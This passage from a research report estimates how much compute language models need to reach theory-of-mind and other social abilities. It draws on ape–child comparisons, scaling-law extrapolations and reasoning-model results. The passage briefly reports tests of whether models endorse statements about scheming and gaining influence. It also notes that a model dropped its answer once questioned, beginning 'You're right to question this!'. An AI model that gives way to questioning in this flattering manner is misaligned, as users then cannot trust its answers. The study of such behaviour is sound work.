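| – Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| – Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for dealing with other people. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

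The overall social score makes the gap in understanding others look bigger than it is. The score is the unweighted average of three scales (social learning, communication and theory of mind), and social learning accounts for about two-thirds of the 38-point gap between children and chimpanzees. The social learning scale is a single task with three trials, in which the participant has to copy someone's demonstration of how to solve a problem. The gap on theory of mind is 25 points, and the chimpanzees did as well as the children on one of the communication tasks, pointing at a cup to get the reward inside.

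Guessing also affects the comparison, because a lucky guess is possible on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Lucky guesses raise weak scores on the physical tasks, which narrows any differences there.

One objection is that humans ran the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, reply that for many of these tasks, earlier research found that apes do equally well with a human or another ape. The children were also the shyest of the three groups, so shyness towards the testers is unlikely to explain the apes' lower scores, though human testers could still have given the children other advantages.

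Herrmann and colleagues themselves raise a more interesting doubt. The children also beat the apes on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as finding the reward when only one cup rattles. Perhaps humans are better at reasoning about anything they can't see, including other people's minds.

### Did the extra compute buy the social lead?

The chimpanzees in this study were ten years old on average, four times the age of the children. The children's brains were three times as large but had had a quarter of the time to learn, so the children had used about 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 times as much lifetime compute as the chimpanzees. If chimpanzees stop learning at five, when their brains stop growing, the ratio is 1.5, which is still close to one.

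The children and apes had used about the same lifetime compute when they were tested, so we would expect roughly equal physical scores. Those scores are therefore weaker evidence against general intelligence than they seem. But the children already led on the social tasks, well before a longer childhood could have contributed. A bigger brain may learn more from the same experience, as bigger language models do from the same text, but then the children should also have led on the physical tasks. Something other than lifetime compute seems to explain most of the social lead, and the obvious candidates are inborn skills and what the children had learned from the people around them.

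Results from other animals support the same conclusion. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave these tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than an ape's, and got results largely similar to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports the same for ravens, whose brains are no bigger than a walnut. If such large differences in brain size make little difference to scores, tripling brain size is unlikely to explain a jump from 36% to 74%.

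### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Herrmann and colleagues designed their study to test the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, children are born with a few strong skills for learning from other people, and use them to acquire most of what makes adult humans seem clever, including language, tool use and mathematics.

Tomasello and Moll write that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would end up thinking much like an ape, because the child would have the ability to absorb culture but no culture to absorb. Nobody can run that experiment, but if they are right, the 6-to-10 multiple leaves out culture, the most important factor. In machine-learning terms, a human is like a somewhat larger model trained on completely different data.

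Culture may also be why the brain grew. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated on a computer how brains evolve when larger ones have drawbacks but can store more useful knowledge. Under a narrow set of conditions, brain size and knowledge increase each other. Individuals copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations, which makes larger brains worth having despite their drawbacks, and larger brains copy and store still more. One of those conditions is accurate copying, the skill on which the children and the chimpanzees differed most.

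Living apes provide a little evidence for the hypothesis. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where living conditions are alike, and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. The hypothesis predicts this result, but with only two species, many other differences between them could also explain it.

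### Do apes understand false beliefs?

Herrmann's study did not include a false-belief test, and the children would probably have failed one. They were about 30 months old, and children do worse than chance on these tests until about 41 months. The study therefore can't show how extra brain size affects false-belief understanding, the ability that language-model researchers have measured most.

Apes had failed false-belief tests for years. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tested 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans with a method developed for infants, which needs no language or deliberate choice. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked just before a person in a scene acted. They tended to look where the person wrongly believed an object to be, even though the apes themselves had seen it removed.

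Researchers disagree about what this means. Krupenye and colleagues claim that apes understand false beliefs "at least on an implicit level". But an ape could also pass the test by following a simple rule, such as "people go back to where they last saw a thing", without any idea of belief. A follow-up article, *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability to anticipate* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2017), discusses why apes passed this test after failing earlier ones. An ability that appears in where apes look but not in what they choose is at best a limited form of what a six-year-old does with the Maxi story.

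The data on where apes look fit both readings, but each gives a compute estimate a different starting point. If apes already track false beliefs, the ability predates the growth of the human brain, and the extra size can at most have made it easier to use. If apes only follow a rule, humans may have gained the whole ability with a brain three times the size of an ape's.

### What made primate brains grow?

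The multiple of 6 to 10 would be more informative about social ability if the extra brain had evolved for social purposes. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is that it did, because living in larger groups means keeping track of more allies, rivals and obligations, which takes a larger brain. The main evidence is that primates in larger groups tend to have larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that this relationship doesn't hold outside the primates, although other measures of social life do correlate with brain size in some birds and mammals.

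The rival explanation is that primates evolved large brains to find food. Fruit ripens in different places at different times, and getting at nuts or insects takes skill. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared primate species and found that diet predicted brain size but sociality did not. *The lemur baseline*, another study using Herrmann's tests, notes that the explanations don't exclude one another, and a brain that evolved for finding fruit could well have been useful for social maneuvering too.

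Even if Dunbar's hypothesis were clearly right, we couldn't use it to estimate how much social skill improves as brain size increases. Group size is a poor measure of social skill, and, as Herrmann and colleagues also note, its correlation with brain size doesn't show which abilities the additional tissue supports.

### Would AI systems make the same jump?

People debating AI mostly use the comparison between chimpanzees and humans as evidence about how fast AI could improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that humans became far more capable than their relatives after a short time and a modest change to the brain, so AI systems could improve just as abruptly. If social ability improves this way, a curve fitted to models from before the abrupt improvement would greatly overstate the compute needed to achieve it.

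The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or for passing on knowledge, so it could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at both (quoted in Ngo, 2020, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). Once evolution did select for those skills, progress looked sudden. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should pick up such gains gradually.

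Christiano's reply is more convincing for overall usefulness than for a single social ability. He grants that features nobody is optimising can change quickly. Few developers train a model specifically to track false beliefs, so this skill could in principle improve suddenly while overall usefulness rises steadily.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis suggests another reason to expect no jump. Early humans gained the skills to learn from culture at about the same time as they built up a growing stock of it, and each made the other more valuable. Language models have had a huge stock of human writing from the start, and it won't suddenly multiply as the models grow. This seems right about the supply of text, but the ability to use that text could still arrive abruptly.

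Ngo thinks Christiano's argument is plausible but far from conclusive. He separates general skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. In his view chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two and seriously lack only the cultural ones. He considers three possible reasons:

- Cultural skills aren't much use until a species is good at other things (40%).
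- They would be useful, but evolution didn't select for them directly (45%).
- They are too complex to evolve without strong general and social skills (15%).

The percentages are his rough estimates of the chance that each is the main reason. Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. The first could produce a jump even under steady optimisation, because the value of copying rises steeply with accuracy. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives about 10 rounds of copying on average, compared with about 20 at 95%.

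Ngo's distinction between cultural and social abilities matters a good deal for compute estimates. Most of the gap between apes and humans in Herrmann's study comes from imitation, which Ngo would call cultural. The abilities this report covers, attributing beliefs and predicting behaviour, are closer to what he calls social, where the apes were not nearly as far behind.

Language models haven't shown a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans when scaled up by a similar factor. In Trott and colleagues' fit, tripling a model's parameters was associated with a gain of about 4 percentage points on the false-belief passages. In the persuasion experiments, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. However, these models had all learned from human text, so they may already be past the transition that Yudkowsky has in mind. The slopes make a sudden gain from scaling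 up by a factor of 6 to 10 look unlikely, but they don't rule out a threshold at larger scales.

### The price of a whole brain

The comparison with apes gives only a ratio, but other researchers have tried to estimate the brain's computation in absolute terms. Joseph Carlsmith summarises the best-known attempt in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals that cross synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each brain cell fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed.

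These figures are for running a brain-like system, not training one. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis to study how much compute training might take. The simplest way to estimate training compute from these figures is to multiply them by the time a person spends learning. Children get half of false-belief questions right at about 44 months, or 1.2 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed about a ninth as much before it stayed above chance on the false-belief passages. But Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives a range of about 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP for the child, so the child may well have used less than the model.

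The bigger problem is that the 1.2 × 10²³ figure covers everything the child has learned by 44 months, which also includes seeing, walking, talking and recognising dozens of people. To estimate how much compute understanding beliefs takes, we would need to know what share of the brain's work goes into it.

Carlsmith's attempt to do something similar for vision shows how hard that is. A program that recognises objects in photographs at about a human pace, ten per second, uses roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up by neuron count alone would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per second for the whole brain, at least a thousand times less than his main estimate. Much of the discrepancy could arise because the visual cortex does far more than name objects, and the program doesn't fully match people even at that.

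Vision is one of the best-understood things the brain does, but researchers haven't agreed on what share of neurons is used for understanding beliefs, so there is no reliable figure to scale from. Even a reliable share would leave out most of the compute needed, because a child also has to follow the story and remember where the chocolate was to answer the question about Maxi. Similarly, a language model has to learn to read before it can learn what Maxi believes.

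## How far can these curves be extended beyond the models they were fitted on?

Brain comparisons can't show how much compute a single ability needs, so the estimates have to rest on curves fitted to language models, and some of those curves are extended far beyond the models they were fitted on. Ziems and colleagues took their slope for the panel study from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. Their starting model, Yi 1.5 34B, used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, and the target is over 1,000 times that, or at least 7 million times the compute of the largest run behind the slope. The false-belief curve is extended much less. The estimate is 11 times the parameters of OLMo 2 13B, or about 140 billion, which is 4.5 times the size of the largest model in that fit.

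Researchers have checked these forecasts against models trained with roughly 10 to 4,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The results are good for loss and mixed for test scores, but there are almost none for social abilities.

### Loss, a few hundred times out

In 2026 William Held and Marin, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi. They fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and recorded in advance the loss they expected from the largest. That model had 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train, about 300 times as much as any run in the fit. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models. With the exponent of 0.048 from OpenAI's law for general text, a 0.2% error in loss would change a compute estimate by only about 4%.

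The fitting method mattered a good deal, though. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs. The Delphi team's own forecast missed the loss by 0.018 on average. The standard formula, with separate terms for model size and data, missed by 0.149 when fitted to the 81 smaller runs. At GPT-3's loss of 1.73 and with the same exponent as before, an error of 0.018 would shift a compute estimate by about a quarter, and an error of 0.149 would shift it by a factor of about six.

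Loss forecasts have also been accurate outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-collision data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The worst forecast was off by 0.66%.

Some extrapolations have failed. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a plain power law, with no floor, extended from the smaller models of a family to the three largest. It predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on LAMBADA from 22% to 6% for one version of the models, and to 10% for another. Finnveden's estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP relied on the assumption that failed here, that progress on LAMBADA would continue at its early pace. A forecast that underestimates the loss also underestimates how many times more compute is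 needed.

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) extends the loss curves of two training methods to predict how much compute is needed for one to overtake the other. The extended curves cross at 4 to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the actual crossover came at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰, so the forecast overestimated the compute needed by a factor of at least 13. One curve became inaccurate before 10 times the compute it was fitted on, and the other before 30 times.

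If the curve keeps its shape, the error should be only moderately larger when extrapolating by a factor of 7 million than by a factor of 300. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of a slightly wrong exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance, and the logarithm of 7 million is only 2.8 times that of 300. But estimating the curve's floor adds further uncertainty, and a change in the training text or procedure can alter the curve itself, which ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in a simulation that such intervals were too narrow beyond the fitted range.

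### Test scores, one at a time

Estimating the compute multiple for a social ability usually requires a forecast of accuracy as well as loss. Meta's forecast for its Llama 3 flagship was only slightly low at 3,800 times the compute of the largest fixed-budget run, but it covered a single test, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge.

The model ladder covers more tests. For the 7-billion-parameter target model, which used about 80 times the compute of the largest ladder run, Bhagia and colleagues report these errors as a percentage of the true value:

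| Test | Subject | Error in loss | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | how a scene continues | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Social IQa | social situations | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 1.3% | 10.6% |
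| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 7.0% | 16.9% |

The largest error is on a test that Meta predicted well despite extrapolating much further. The second stage, predicting accuracy from loss, was probably easier for Meta because it included the larger Llama 2 models in the fit, while Bhagia and colleagues had only their ladder of small models.

A good loss forecast doesn't guarantee a good accuracy forecast. On OpenBookQA the predicted loss was nearly right but the predicted accuracy was off by a tenth, while on CommonsenseQA the predicted loss was well off but the predicted accuracy was fairly close. The encouraging result for social abilities, on Social IQa, was partly luck, because the two stages erred in opposite directions and their errors partly cancelled out. Given the model's true loss, the second curve would have missed its Social IQa accuracy by 4.7%. The errors may not cancel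 out for another model.

Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to check beforehand which forecasts are likely to be less accurate. They measured how much the loss on each test varied across the last ten saved versions of their largest ladder model. Tests with noisier loss tended to have larger errors in their accuracy forecasts (r = 0.82). The researchers suspect that small tests, such as OpenBookQA with its 500 questions, are especially prone to this problem.

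The false-belief set has 192 passages. At 75% accuracy, a score on 192 independent questions has a standard error of about 3 points. In Trott and colleagues' fit, a 3-point difference corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in parameters. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the passages are variations on only twelve scenarios.

### How a better model gets the answer wrong

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the right answer, while accuracy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. For example, a model that gives 40% to the right answer out of four is correct if the other three get 20% each, but wrong if one of them gets 50%.

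The same thing can happen on a false-belief passage with two possible locations. In this invented example, "box" is right:

| Model | "Box" | "Basket" | Other words | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5% | 85% | 2.3 | right |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.2 | wrong |
| Large | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.6 | right |

The small model barely follows the story and happens to give the box a higher probability than the basket. The medium model has learned that the answer must be one of the two places in the story, so it gives both a higher probability than the small model does, but the basket's rises more and overtakes the box's. The medium model therefore gets the question wrong, even though its loss is nearly half the small model's.

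Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect with five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the probability that models gave to the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they used the right answer's share of the total probability given to all the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

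Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such accidents don't average out over many questions. The OLMo 2 results show one way this can happen. After "thinks", the 13B model chose the same wrong option, the old location, on most of the true-belief passages.

The obvious remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well. This might be possible, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues later tried an intermediate loss that takes wrong answers into account, and their forecasts got worse for several tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The diagnosis seems right, but nobody has used it to make reliably better forecasts.

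### How often there is a trend at all

These extrapolations assume that scores follow some trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly as loss on general text fell. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed low before a sudden rise.

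This is a serious problem for estimates like Gwern's that start from general text prediction. Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Ziems and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by measuring loss on the social task itself, but their earlier results show that this doesn't produce a usable trend for every task either.

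I don't think 39% is a good estimate of the share of abilities that improve predictably, because some of the irregularity comes from the testing. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two separate studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Social IQa would have been the most relevant task here, but Lourie and colleagues had to exclude it because the software behind the earlier study had contained wrong answer labels.

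*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the irregularity to prompts and scoring. When models answered MMLU questions with a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When the prompt still listed the options but the letter and full text of each answer were scored together, compute explained 61%. The best accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.0% with the first method and 81.3% with the second.

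A better format may not be enough to make the curves for false-belief tests safe to extend. Changing "thinks" to "goes to get" changes which stories a model gets right, so a format could show a smooth trend while hiding failures that appear with the other wording.

### Are sudden gains real?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the "sudden rise" group. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models below a certain size score no better than chance, while larger ones do far better. They called these emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump can be an artefact of scoring. If a test gives no credit for partial progress, or has too few questions to detect small improvements, steady progress will look sudden.

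The false-belief set can illustrate this. It has sixteen versions of each scenario, and a strict examiner might say that a model understands a scenario only if it gets all sixteen right. Suppose that accuracy on single passages rises by a steady 8 points with every tenfold increase in parameters, and that mistakes are independent:

| Parameters | Passages right | Scenarios with all sixteen right |
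|---|---|---|
| starting model | 75% | 1% |
| 10 times | 83% | 5% |
| 100 times | 91% | 22% |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 85% |

With twelve scenarios, the first two models would probably pass none or one and the last about ten, so someone who saw only the right-hand column would report a breakthrough.

The two sides disagree about whether a sharp rise in the strict score can be predicted from smaller models. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right, a researcher can use the middle column to estimate when the rise will begin. But if the ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, a curve fitted to smaller models can't predict it.

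Marin Community reports that below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models' accuracy on standard benchmarks stays near chance while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly, which supports the scoring explanation. This matters for the social estimates too, since all of Ziems and colleagues' controlled models are below that level. But a better metric doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which some breakthroughs remained after the metric was changed, and Schaeffer and colleagues mention a study in which abilities could be predicted only after general loss had fallen below a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues' own 2024 results also qualify the earlier reply, because the Brier score, which gives partial credit, was hardly easier to predict than other scores once the wrong options were taken into account.

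My table also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because real mistakes on these passages aren't independent. A model that always names the old location after "thinks" will fail every scenario, however well it does on the other passages. Its strict score would stay at zero until it stopped making that mistake, and could then rise abruptly. The average over all passages would give little warning of that rise, though separate scores for each kind of passage might.

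### Same training, different rates

An exponent measured on one task or group may not apply to the next, even when the models are identical. Held and colleagues trained 255 models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three text collections, and compared how fast different losses fell. They divide one loss by the other:

G = γ × C^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two losses, γ sets its initial size, and Δβ is the difference between the two losses' exponents. As compute grows, the group that starts behind catches up if Δβ is negative and falls further behind if Δβ is positive.

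The gaps between subjects on MMLU narrowed as compute increased. For models trained on a collection of openly licensed text, loss was initially 29% higher on humanities questions and 16% higher on social science questions than on science and mathematics questions. By 10²⁰ FLOP, the losses on all subjects were within 5% of each other.

With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English but grew by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English and 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. Across ten varieties, the rate of change correlated with the number of English speakers online (r of about 0.82 to 0.84). Similarly, survey predictions did better for countries whose cities appear often in web text.

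Because the exponents are small, these small differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute. By 10²⁰ FLOP, models trained on the openly licensed text were about 5% worse on Nigerian than on American English. If loss falls with an exponent of 0.05, closing a 5% gap takes about 2.7 times as much compute (1.05²⁰). A ranking from small models can also be wrong for larger ones. Singaporean English started behind Nigerian English and overtook it at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

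Held and colleagues also tested whether the models endorse risky statements. Agreement with statements about gaining influence rose with compute, while agreement with statements about scheming stayed flat or fell. But the probabilities all stayed within a few points of 50%, and endorsing influence doesn't show that a model can influence anyone. The persuasion experiments are much better evidence of that ability.

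### What equal steps cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling would be inefficient even if a curve held for as far as anyone needs. When a score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each equal gain multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. In the false-belief fit, closing the 8.2-point gap between the best model and people would take about 10.6 times as many parameters, and another 8.2 points would multiply that by 10.6 again, for a total of about 112 times as many.

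Loss follows a power law, which is less extreme but still steep. With OpenAI's exponent of about 0.05, the compute needed grows with the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

The arithmetic is right, but halving the loss is an odd way to measure progress. Ord calls the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 very perceptible, yet it took about 70 times the compute, and at this exponent that lowers the loss by only about 19%. He also raises the main objection to his argument, that practical value may rise much faster than technical measures of quality. For example, under the strict scoring with sixteen versions of each story, three successive tenfold increases in parameters each add 8 points to the passage score, but they add 4, 17 and then 63 points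 to the share of scenarios that a model gets completely right.

A model's practical value can also rise more slowly than its score. The experiments with single political messages suggest that a campaign whose model already stays on topic every time might gain almost nothing from a further fall in loss.

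## How far can training methods and thinking time replace training compute?

The compute multiples given so far assume a fixed training method, but developers often change their methods. They pick different training text, add new kinds of post-training, and let models write out their reasoning before answering. If one of these changes raises a score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the developer can reach that score without the larger training run.

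### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such changes by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. To calculate it, researchers take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with and without the new method. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the method. The gain is C′ / C.

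When scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, this becomes

gain = 10^(points added / points per tenfold increase)

In Trott and colleagues' fit to false-belief scores, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 8 points. A method that added 10 points on the same passages would match the gain from about 18 times as many parameters (10^(10/8)). Training that larger model would take about 18 times the compute on the same amount of text, or about 320 times if the text grew in proportion to the parameters. The slope ranges from 4 to 12 points, so the same 10-point gain could match anywhere from 7 times the parameters (at 12 points) to 320 times (at 4 points).

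Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for methods that other researchers had published by 2023:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and picking the best with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | unchanged |
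| InstructGPT, OpenAI's training on human preferences | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | unchanged |

Fine-tuning for such methods typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Many of the gains are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and looked for cases where a small model with the method beat a larger one without it.

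The InstructGPT row shows why a gain should be reported with the test used to measure it. More training compute tends to help on almost everything, but a method may help on only one kind of task. These figures come mostly from tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and language, so they can't be applied to social abilities.

### Reasoning models on altered stories

Developers train reasoning models, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave social tests to four of these models: Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. They also tested Claude with its thinking switched off, which gives the most direct comparison of performance with and without thinking.

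Claude scored 100% on standard false-belief stories, both with and without thinking. On true-or-false questions about facts in the story and what characters think about each other's thoughts, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

The difference was larger on new stories modelled on Ullman's alterations. Claude's unweighted average across the fourteen reported scores was 71% with thinking and 50% without. The other three models averaged between 64% and 68%.

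In one altered story, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues gave half credit for such corrections and take them as a sign that the model could already solve the problem, but not reliably. They think reasoning mainly improves reliability and doesn't add a new ability.

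The correction is weak evidence for this, because the follow-up question is itself a hint. Claude's second answer began "You're right to question this!", and a model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would get the same half credit. De Haan and colleagues propose a better test: give the model without reasoning training many attempts at each question and count how often at least one is right. They didn't run this test, and Claude with thinking off is not such a model, because it has still had reasoning training.

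Using extra inference compute to take the majority answer from repeated attempts reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, right or wrong. If a model answers a two-option question correctly in 60% of attempts, the majority answer from 15 independent attempts will be correct about 79% of the time. If the model is right in only 40% of attempts, that figure falls to about 21%. Correcting some errors would therefore still require a different model.

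Some errors remained even with thinking. In another story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain sight, so he should look on the suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. All the models scored zero on this type of story. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving it requires picturing the scene, but Claude's reasoning suggests that it recognised a familiar puzzle and stopped checking the details.

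### More thinking, different mistakes

De Haan and colleagues also use results from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025). One of its tests uses reworded stories like Maxi's, with separate scores for false and true beliefs. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have a setting that controls how much reasoning they do, while GPT-4o is an ordinary model.

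| Model and effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

For o3-mini, more thinking raised false-belief accuracy by 37 points, to close to 100%, but lowered true-belief accuracy by about as much, so the average didn't change. Testing only false beliefs would therefore have overstated the benefit. Larger OLMo 2 models showed a similar trade-off. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since more thinking improved o1's true-belief score and left its false-belief score almost unchanged.

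Another test, FANToM, gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation. On the strictest measure, GPT-4o scored 11% and o1 at high effort scored 38%. De Haan and colleagues interpret this as support for their view, because a small gain in reliability can raise the score a lot when every answer must be right, as it did when a model had to get all sixteen versions of a story right. But o3-mini scored only 2% at high effort, which they can't explain.

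Kim and colleagues found that ordinary models told to think step by step did better than several reasoning models, including o3-mini and R1. Their own method, thought-tracing, keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about what a character believes. It beat the reasoning models in nearly every comparison, with much shorter reasoning. These results are compatible with de Haan and colleagues' more favourable conclusion about reasoning models, because de Haan and colleagues compared them with ordinary models that were not told to think step by step. A short chain of thought seems to provide much of the benefit, and reasoning training may add little beyond it on these tests.

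### Does longer reasoning do harm?

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that long reasoning can even lower social scores. It compares nine models on three tests. The clearest decline was on Hi-ToM, which asks belief questions up to the fourth order (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 69% at its highest. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 55%, while DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it is based on, scored 69%.

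Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLMs' Social Reasoning*, found the opposite for the same two DeepSeek models. They also took many of their questions from Hi-ToM, and on the harder part of their set, V3 scored 58% and R1 scored 81%.

A limit on answer length could explain the conflict. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for models that supported a limit. That is roughly 8,200 characters, at about four characters per token. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If the cap applied to R1, it may have cut off many of those responses before they reached an answer.

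When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. They take this as evidence that moderate reasoning works better, but the score may have risen largely because the model could finish its answer. In a different study that allowed 32,768 tokens, the same model scored 66% on Hi-ToM with step-by-step reasoning.

The cap probably doesn't explain everything. Answers were less likely to be extremely long on ToMATO, a test based on conversations between role-playing models, yet reasoning models still scored lower than their ordinary counterparts in every pairing. On the third test, ToMBench, reasoning models scored higher in every pairing. Most of these differences were under 6 points.

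Thinking also changed which questions a model got right. On the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking, and 39 only without it. A system that used thinking only on the questions where it helps would do better than either setting. Gong and colleagues tried a simple version of this, which cut off the reasoning once the model had written "wait" too many times. This raised scores on Hi-ToM by up to 13 points but made little difference on ToMBench for most models.

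### Training without social examples

Hou and colleagues used the same questions to compare the effects of model size and reasoning training. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised scores on the easier questions from 60% to 81%. Scores on the harder questions rose from 40% to 52% at 32 billion parameters, and then only to 54% at 72 billion.

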